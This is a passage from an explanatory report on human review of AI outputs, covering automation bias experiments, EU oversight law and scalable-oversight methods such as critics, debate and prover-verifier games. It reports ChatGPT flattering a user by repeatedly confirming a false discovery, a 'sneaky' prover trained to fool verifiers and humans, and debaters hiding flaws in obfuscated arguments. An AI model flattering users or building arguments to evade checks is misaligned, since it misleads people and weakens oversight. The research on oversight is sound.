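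Brooks was not especially gullible, since he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. Each time it reassured him, but it was also the source of the claims he was checking. Fifty approvals from one chatbot, in one long conversation where it keeps referring back to its earlier praise, may be worth no more than the first. ChatGPT could also answer each doubt as he raised it, which a printed proof cannot do.

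A second opinion ended Brooks's belief in his discovery. He described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which told him that the chance of its being real was close to zero. When he then confronted ChatGPT, it admitted that the discovery was not genuine. Gemini may have done better because it was a different model, or because it saw only a description of the claim, without three weeks of encouragement. Either way, the check was useful because it did not depend on the conversation that had convinced him. The experts he had contacted might have provided a similar check, but most did not reply.

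One man's experience cannot show how often this happens. Studies of AI persuasion have much larger samples, but they do not measure that frequency either. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. This fits the RLHF results, where models also became more convincing without becoming more often right.

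The 2026 study did not test whether people can tell a sound proof or statistical analysis from an unsound one. Someone who donates to charity after talking with an AI system has not necessarily made a mistake, so researchers cannot calculate a miss rate from the size of the donations. To measure a miss rate, they would have to let an AI system argue for both true and false mathematical claims, give listeners time to check, and count how many false claims the listeners accept and how many true ones they reject.

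## What makes a human reviewer catch errors

Allan Brooks could ask ChatGPT for a reality check in seconds, but checking its mathematics himself would have taken years of study. Reviewers face a milder form of this choice when they can either accept an answer at once or spend an afternoon checking it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from it. If so, people accept wrong answers partly because checking doesn't seem worth the effort, and an organisation can change that by making checking easier or more rewarding.

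### When a check is worth the effort

A rough inequality captures the idea. A reviewer will check an answer if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is what she would lose by passing a wrong answer, and c is what the check costs her. Suppose 5% of an AI system's analyses are wrong, a check finds 80% of errors, and passing an error costs her $500 in pay or reputation. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20 to her. If she values her time at $60 an hour, she will spend up to 20 minutes on it. Her employer stands to lose $50,000 from the same error and would want her to spend up to 33 hours.

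If the developers then cut the error rate to 0.5%, a check is worth two minutes of her time to her, but still more than three hours to her employer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon which also suggests that, as AI systems become more reliable, organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee them. The low-prevalence effect also makes rare errors harder to notice, even for people who are trying.

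Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 people, most of whom had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

The drawn path made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted on small and medium mazes, but it reduced the number on the largest, which were 50 squares wide. Following a line through a maze that size is quick compared with the tedium of solving it alone. When the path came as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up") instead, people accepted about as many wrong suggestions as with no explanation. In another version the path changed colour after it crossed a wall, and none of the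 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also made people accept fewer wrong suggestions.

The maze experiments show that people check more when checking is easy, but they do not show how to make the crucial step of a research proof easy to check. The bad step in an unsound proof is seldom obvious, and spotting a false citation, like those in some First Proof solutions, takes knowledge of the literature.

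Rewarding people for the wrong thing can also lead them to avoid information that might reveal a problem. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers decided on real $10,000 loans with the help of an AI's predictions. When their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women and non-white borrowers.

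### Explanations that make an answer easier to verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI system's explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the system's answer. Most explanations instead describe how the system reached its answer. For example, a program that judges whether a review is fake may highlight the words that influenced it most, but a reader can't tell from those words whether the review is fake. The paper gives this as the reason that explanations have done less than many researchers hoped to help people trust AI systems to the right degree.

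They compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science. It may take impossibly long to find a way to colour the points of a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once. The path through the maze is also easy to check. This help can be one-sided, though. A valid path proves that an exit is reachable, but an invalid path does not prove that it is unreachable, just as a failed proof does not make the theorem false.

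Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and ask whether people given an AI's advice and explanation did better than both the people alone and the AI alone. In five cases the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either alone. In the other 24 it did not, and people with the AI never clearly benefited from the explanation. In three of those 24 they still did better than either alone, but they also did so without the explanation. The split is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. The theory that explanations help when they allow people to verify the answer would be more convincing if somebody classified the explanations first and ran the experiments afterwards.

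A written proof is meant to let a reader verify the theorem, so by this standard it should be an excellent explanation. It falls short when checking a line takes as much skill as proving it, or when there are too many lines to check. Parts of a statistical analysis are easier to check, since a reader can recompute a p-value or repeat a multiplication in a minute.

### Written rationales and deference

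Language models can easily add a paragraph of reasons to any recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested how such paragraphs affect evaluators' decisions in a real competition for ideas to improve health care. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 entries should go forward. Some worked without AI, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

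The rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendation, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw the recommendation alone. The rationales also seemed to lead people to reject promising but unconventional entries. The team's earlier paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reports that on subjective criteria, evaluators followed the AI 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. Reasons made no difference on the objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the application. This is roughly what Fok and Weld would predict. Experts and non-experts responded to the reasons in the same way.

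Accounts of the study differ on whether AI advice with rationales was better than no AI. According to the 2025 conference paper, both kinds of AI advice improved on human screening. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), which cites a 2026 version, only the bare recommendations did. The quality of an untested idea is also hard to measure, so a similar experiment in which every question had a right answer is useful.

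Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student had passed a course or whether somebody earned above a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Three groups also read its explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations led people to follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong, and accuracy did not change noticeably. The researchers had expected the most persuasive explanations to lower accuracy but found no clear sign of that. Learning the right answer after every question may have protected participants, and reviewers of proofs rarely get that feedback.

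As a precaution, a reviewer can look at the AI's conclusion and the evidence before reading its argument. This is impossible with a proof, because the argument is the thing under review, but the reviewer can at least ignore the model's summary of why the proof works.

### Checking figures from emissions tables

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) examined a much simpler kind of review. They showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, such as a company's supply-chain emissions in 2020, and participants had to say whether it was right. The researchers had written these values themselves, imitating errors that language models make on such tables.

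The researchers varied three things at random. The values given with the first three tables were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. Some participants had to type in the right value when they flagged an error, while others only had to flag it. The researchers also told half of the participants that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus. They then measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

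The typing requirement had the clearest effect. People who had to supply the right value flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong values. The preprint, but not the article's abstract, also reports that these people rejected fewer *correct* values and were slightly more accurate overall, at 68% against 66%. That difference disappeared after adjustment for other variables. So the extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object, without making them worse at telling right values from wrong ones. The requirement is still a bad choice where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group flag errors and another correct them.

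The first three values made no meaningful difference. Perhaps people judged each table separately, or perhaps they already had opinions about AI that three tables could not change. A run of errors also can make a reviewer more careful only if she notices them.

The bonus had no meaningful effect either, but this is weak evidence against the cost-benefit account. The bonus was worth 7.5 pence to the average participant and required beating nine tenths of the others, whereas the maze solvers earned up to 50 cents for each right answer. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to catch some of the errors, and a bonus could not have changed that.

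| Suggested value | Share of people who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong because of a misspelt number, such as confused digits | 82% |
| Wrong because it came from another year or category | about 77% |
| Wrong under the definitions in the instructions | 31% |
| Right, but only under a technical accounting rule | 21% |

How often reviewers caught an error varied by around 50 percentage points with the kind of error, but by only about two with the design of the task. Most people could compare a number with a table, but few could apply the definitions, even though they were shown at the bottom of every screen. A manager who wants reviewers to miss fewer errors that depend on definitions should probably look for different reviewers before redesigning the form.

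Attitudes to AI mattered more than age or sex. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those who were sceptical caught more of the wrong values and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. This is compatible with the finding that Greek teachers deferred to an AI's harsh grades despite distrusting it, because a profession can be too deferential overall while its more sceptical members defer less. However, the experiment did not assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have differed in other ways, and persuading people to be sceptical might not make them better reviewers. The experiment also had no group that read the tables without suggestions, so it cannot show whether the suggestions helped.

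### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who writes down her own answer before seeing the machine's will notice if she switches to it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea and two others with 199 people who made decisions about the nutrients in photographed meals. In one design, people made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and could then revise their decision. In another they had to wait for the advice, and in the third they saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explanations did.

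The designs had three drawbacks. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, people also accepted less of the AI's *correct* advice. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction will tend to reject them. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least. The main comparison also pools the three designs, so it is weaker evidence for the first-judgement rule in particular.

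Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI that favoured some racial groups. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) reports that people showed little bias when they chose alone but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. If each person had recorded a choice before seeing the recommendation, they and their employer could at least have seen how far it moved them.

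*DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes a document-assessment tool that hides the AI's evaluation until the reviewer has completed her own, then shows the two side by side. This loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save, because the reviewer does the whole job first. It would not work for a long proof, since few referees could prove the theorem themselves. A quicker version would be to read only the statement of the theorem, write down which part should be difficult to prove, and then check how the proof handles that part. This would suit AI-written proofs that rush the hard step, but there seems to be no experiment on it.

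### Planting known errors

An organisation can slip arguments with known flaws into a reviewer's ordinary work and count how many she catches. Airport security services similarly use software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends the practice to banks whose staff review AI outputs, along with rotating the reviewers and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic". The article reports no test of these recommendations.

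*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) reports several attempts to get people to miss fewer rare targets in pictures, most of which failed. One method that worked was interrupting the search with short sessions in which targets were common and people learned at once whether they had been right. When targets became rare again, people remained more willing to report one. They missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms, because they had not become better at seeing targets.

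Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 AI-written analyses a year, 10 of them unsound, and her employer adds 40 with planted errors. Her workload rises by 4%, and the share of unsound analyses rises from 1% to almost 5%. If she misses 12 of the 40, her miss rate on such errors is probably between 18% and 45%. Her employer could not have estimated this rate from the 10 analyses that were already unsound, because nobody knows which ones they are. The employer has to remove every planted error before the analysis reaches a client.

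The measured rate applies only to the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. Altering figures in a table tests only how well reviewers spot altered figures, which was the easy part of the emissions task. The most useful errors to plant are probably real ones that earlier reviewers missed and somebody found later. Coney also suggests studying such cases and asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with low accuracy is a warning sign.

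### Time and the freedom to refuse

A reviewer needs enough time to check, but more time does not reliably produce better checking. In the emissions experiment, the time people spent on the task barely correlated with their accuracy. After adjustment for other variables, slower people caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. The students in Selden and Selden's interviews judged proofs much better by the end of an hour, but they had a teacher asking them questions.

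Giving reviewers enough time can also remove the reason for using AI. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the example of a system that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying. A bank that reports only the three minutes will have trouble justifying the 11 hours to its managers, and will probably press its staff to go faster.

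A reviewer's authority to reject an output depends on how much effort rejection takes, as well as on the rules. If she can approve with one click but must write a report to reject, she faces a heavier version of the typing requirement in the emissions experiment. An organisation could ask for the same written reason for approval and rejection, or let reviewers flag a problem without solving it. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers also object less when an objection needs extra documents, but this remains untested.

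People who are free to reject recommendations may still reject the wrong ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool, then gradually returned to their old habits. The judges clearly had the authority to overrule the tool, but whether defendants benefited depends on whether the judges or the tool had been right.

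### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone, and people with the AI's help. On average, people with the AI's help did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks. Tasks that required people to create something showed a small average gain, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

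People and AI working together tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, and tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. People who are good at a task are presumably also better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

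A reviewer can go from useful to harmful even if her own performance stays the same, as a small calculation shows. Suppose she misses 70% of wrong answers, rejects 5% of right ones, and replaces each answer she rejects with her own, which is right two-thirds of the time.

| Per 1,000 answers | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she puts right | 20 | 10 |
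| Right answers she spoils | 15 | 16 |
| Net effect | +5 | −6 |

The experiments in the meta-analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so hardly any used a modern language model. Newer results are not obviously better. In a 2025 interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy), Alex Moehring described disappointing results from giving AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, adding explanations to the prediction did not make people more accurate.

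However, these comparisons somewhat understate the value of human review, because they usually count every error equally and require the person to give a final answer. A referee can send a proof back without supplying a correct one, so a false alarm takes some of the author's time but does not put a false theorem into print. If one missed error does as much harm as fifty false alarms, the reviewer in the table is well worth having even when the AI is right 95% of the time. An organisation has to decide how much harm each kind of error does before it can say whether the human adds anything.

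### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

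These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, credit and grading students, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They don't apply to a mathematician who referees an AI-written proof, but the Greek teachers' grading task is the kind of use the Act is meant to cover.

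The evidence supports some of these requirements better than others. Competence matters, as the emissions tables showed, and so does the power to reverse an output. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. A warning did not stop Skitka's students from following wrong advice, and a course on AI did not stop the doctors in Pakistan. For some systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other features, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately. The separation is important because busy students working in pairs caught no more errors than students working alone.

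The Act does not set a maximum miss rate or require organisations to measure their miss rate with planted errors. A company could therefore give its staff training, a stop button and a clear right to object without knowing whether they catch errors.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Contracts, consent and specific laws can provide exceptions, but people usually still have a right to ask for human intervention. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a company can't avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine decides. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated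 score can itself be a decision covered by Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it.

But a regulator cannot easily tell from outside whether a person is really deciding. As in the example of Anna and Ben, the regulator cannot tell from how often someone accepts an AI's answers whether she accepts the wrong ones.

### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued roughly as follows:

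1. The policies permit governments to use risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this job. They follow bad advice, override good advice, and do not reliably notice an algorithm's biases.
3. The condition therefore gives little protection, but it makes the algorithm look safe enough to use.
4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch it, and not on the agency that bought the algorithm or the company that built it.

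The argument is still relevant. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that having a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI.

The natural objection is to the second step, because people's ability to oversee a machine is not fixed. The experiments with mazes and meals show that a different design can help them catch more errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. On this view, a bad oversight rule is a reason to write a better one, with planted errors and published miss rates, rather than to give up on oversight.

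The strength of this reply depends on the task. Nobody can work out step by step whether a defendant will commit another crime, and the true answer is known only months later, if at all. Most of Green's examples are of this kind, and almost none of the successful designs come from such tasks. A reviewer of a statistical report or a proof is better placed because she can find the errors on the day she reads it, at least when they are in the argument and not in the data behind it.

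Green still supports testing. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the task and that evidence supports the planned form of human oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it. His critics could accept most of this, but they would still disagree with him about what an agency may do when no evidence exists, which is the usual situation. Green's proposal would require the agency to wait, whereas a rule like Article 14 lets it start using the system once it has designed the oversight, even if nobody has counted the errors that reviewers miss.

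## Using critics and opposing arguers to help a human judge

Some arguments are too long or too hard for any available reviewer, however well trained and paid. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are, usually with help from other AI systems. The helper may criticise the argument or argue against it in a debate. Developers can also train the AI that writes the argument to make it clear enough for a weaker checker to follow.

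### A critic that points to suspected errors

Somebody asked ChatGPT for a program that opens only files in the folder "/safedir". The program it wrote checks whether a file's location begins with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-old". A reviewer might never think of this, but she could confirm it in a minute once somebody mentioned it.

The comment that mentioned it came from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's answers. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe the training in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they were less likely to reward a critique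 that merely sounded good.

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each review.

| Reviewer | Bugs found | False or trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Substantially more | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT | In between |

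Contractors who worked with CriticGPT often deleted its comments but less often added their own. They mainly filtered out its false alarms, so they usually missed the bugs that CriticGPT missed.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed people without it 60% of the time. "Outperformed" here means that other contractors preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help, and 50% would mean no benefit. The contractors preferred critiques by CriticGPT alone to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

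McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly low rating 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat overstates the critic's benefit, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and some contractors may have believed in problems that did not exist.

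The critic did not significantly help contractors with hard competition problems. They saw two programs, one right and one wrong, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running any code. The researchers suspect the comparison was lopsided, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct program and the critic got only one attempt at each critique. People will often want a critic for problems like these, which the model writing the program could solve only after many tries.

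Developers can adjust how much a critic complains. CriticGPT wrote many possible critiques of each answer and kept the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + bonus × number of comments

A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which report more real bugs and more imaginary ones. The best size for the bonus depends on how long it takes to dismiss a false complaint and how much harm a missed bug does.

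Suppose a critic comments on 80% of unsound arguments and 40% of sound ones, and an argument is as likely to be sound as not. The probability that the argument is sound rises from 50% to 75% if the critic doesn't comment, and falls to about 33% if it does. Unlike silence, a comment at least gives the reviewer something specific to check.

Later critics are more precise, at least on some tasks. Experts examined some of the mistakes that the GPT-5 checker reported in AI conference papers and confirmed 83% of them. But this figure measures the checker's precision, not whether its list would help a reviewer judge the papers.

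### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

A critic usually comments once, and the author doesn't reply. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two equally capable systems to argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and rewarding whichever one convinces the judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

Take an argument of 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. The critic says which half contains the false step, and the debate continues with that half only. Then the critic chooses between the halves of the remaining 512 steps, and so on:

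1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After ten rounds, one step is left for the judge to check. An argument of about a million steps would need only twenty rounds. If every step is true, the critic ends at a true step whichever halves it chooses, and the judge accepts the argument.

The critic has to choose correctly in all ten rounds, because one wrong choice leaves only true steps and the judge will then pass an unsound argument. If the critic is right 99% of the time in each round, independently, it reaches the false step in about 90% of debates. At 90% per round it succeeds in only 35%, and if it guesses, its chance is 1 in 1,024. The judge must also recognise that the step is false.

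The proposal included a proof that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only a short computation can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which probably includes many problems she could not settle by reading a single proof. However, the honest debater might need an exponential number of steps, which for a problem described by 100 symbols could mean 2^100, or about 10^30. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, such as 100², even if its opponent uses exponentially many.

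### Does debate help people?

The early experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who had not read the whole passage were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same team, added a round of counter-arguments, which did not help either.

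Debate clearly helped human judges in two later experiments on the same kind of question. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues reported that judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after a "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time with the debate and 60% without it.

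Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with giving the judge no arguments, which is a harder test than comparing it with an adviser who is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues included judges who had no help, but these judges did not have the story either, so they could do little better than guess. The debaters in the two later experiments relied heavily on quotations that the judge knew were genuine, which gave her reliable pieces of a text she had not read. As Khan and colleagues optimised the models, the debaters also became more persuasive and the judges became more accurate.

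Some of the benefit may therefore come from the quotations rather than the debaters' reasoning. Quotations would give someone reviewing a proof no new text, because she already has the whole proof and lacks the skill or time to judge it.

An experiment in which a language model was the judge helps to separate the value of hearing both sides from the value of rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives these results:

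| What the judge saw | Correct on easier questions | Correct on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers on opposite sides who did not answer each other | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement on the easier questions came from hearing both sides. Rebuttal added almost four points on the harder ones, which is a reason to keep it for difficult arguments. A reviewer who cannot arrange a debate could still ask one model for the best case that a proof is right and another for the best case against it.

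Newer experiments have moved to topics on which judges already have opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges of claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time with debate, and AI judges that imitated people with various backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028), a large improvement that still left judges wrong more than four times in ten. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the abstract describes as the benefit carrying over, but the p-value for that increase is 1.0, so it is no evidence of a benefit.

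These results leave open whether people or AI systems make better judges, and the answer may depend on the topic and the model's strength. The gap in ability between debaters and judge also matters. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues compared several oversight methods in 2025 and found that debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but that every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

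### Obfuscated arguments

Halving an argument works only if the critic knows which half contains the flaw. Sometimes the critic can be certain that an argument is flawed without knowing where.

Let x be the product of two secret prime numbers, each about 300 digits long. A dishonest debater claims that x is prime. To support this, she splits the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor of x. Exactly one of the claims about the ranges is false. A computer can quickly show that x is not prime, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the factors of such a number. The critic therefore knows that one of the claims is false but not which one. If each round of debate halved the remaining possibilities, it would take about a thousand rounds to reach a single division that a judge could check, and the critic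 would have to guess which half contained the divisor in every round.

In this example the critic could show the judge the test that proves x is not prime. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano worried about cases where the critic has no such proof to show. They had tested debate with human judges and debaters and fixed several other problems. They then found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this.

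If the judge lets a critic win by saying, "There is an error here, but I cannot find it," she will reject many sound arguments, because a dishonest critic can say the same about any long one. If she dismisses the complaint, she will accept obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater may not know where the error is either, since she could write a long argument for a false conclusion and find every step plausible.

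### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one debater, the prover, splits the argument into steps, and the other, the estimator, gives each step a probability of being true. This method no longer requires the critic to find the false step.

An estimator who knows that one of 1,024 steps is false, but not which, can give every step a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true, or about 99.9%. No single step looks suspicious, but the expected number of false steps is one, which is enough to reject the argument. The prover must then challenge one of the estimates, and the debate moves to that step.

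If the prover challenges a true step, the estimate was too low by only about one part in a thousand, so she gains little. If she splits that step into another 1,024 parts and hides the flaw again, the estimate is off by less than one in a million. She could show that an estimate was badly wrong by finding the false step, but that would expose the flaw in her own argument. The protocol depends on computational indistinguishability, an idea from cryptography. If the prover lacks the computing power to tell the false step from the true ones, she can't exploit the estimator's ignorance of where it is.

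A dishonest estimator can try the same trick on a sound argument. It gives each of 1,024 true steps a probability of 1,023/1,024 and claims that the whole argument is probably wrong. If errors in the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is

(1,023/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 0.37

Each estimate is almost right, so an honest prover will have trouble showing that any of them is wrong. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to assume that the honest prover can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when the estimates for its steps change slightly.

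A chain of 1,024 steps that all have to be true is not stable. Several arguments that back one another up, like Mangano and Giddings's case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, come much closer to being stable. A mathematical proof is usually a chain, and it is unclear how many hard proofs could be rewritten in a stable form. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how well people would judge such a debate.

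### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Critics and debaters have to work with whatever argument the author produces. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to make the argument itself easier to check. They used primary-school word problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family, a large prover and a small verifier. In their main example, training the prover had taken about a thousand times as much computation as training the verifier.

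1. The researchers train the verifier to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. They tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky" and train it on different problems. The helpful prover earns a reward for *correct* solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. They add the prover's new solutions, including those that fooled the verifier, to the verifier's training data.
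4. Both models return to their starting state, and the next round begins with the larger collection of examples.

In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. In an early round, the sneaky prover correctly found that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third round, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. This arithmetic is right, but the prover turned the words into the wrong equation. A reviewer with a calculator would catch the first mistake but could easily miss the second.

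For OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues measured the effect on people by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. The researchers also trained a prover only to reach correct answers. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors made nearly twice as many errors on them as on less optimised solutions. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as they had judged solutions before any of this training, but its ability to solve problems improved only about half as much as the other prover's. The researchers call this smaller improvement a "legibility tax".

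The sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge over the rounds, although this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The training thus produces both a prover that writes more clearly and one that deceives more skilfully. An employer who wants to plant errors in the work a reviewer checks might find the sneaky prover useful.

The method's success depends on the verifier's size. Training was unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the prover, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The method also requires problems with known answers and checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out counts as correct. A clear style makes such mistakes easier to spot, but the training does not directly penalize them. We also don't know how well the benefit would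 carry over from 45-second checks of school arithmetic to checks of a research proof.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding the tax by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other learns to translate those solutions into a form that is easy to check. The translation may not describe how the first model found the answer, but this doesn't matter to a reviewer checking whether the written argument is sound.

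### What is left for the person

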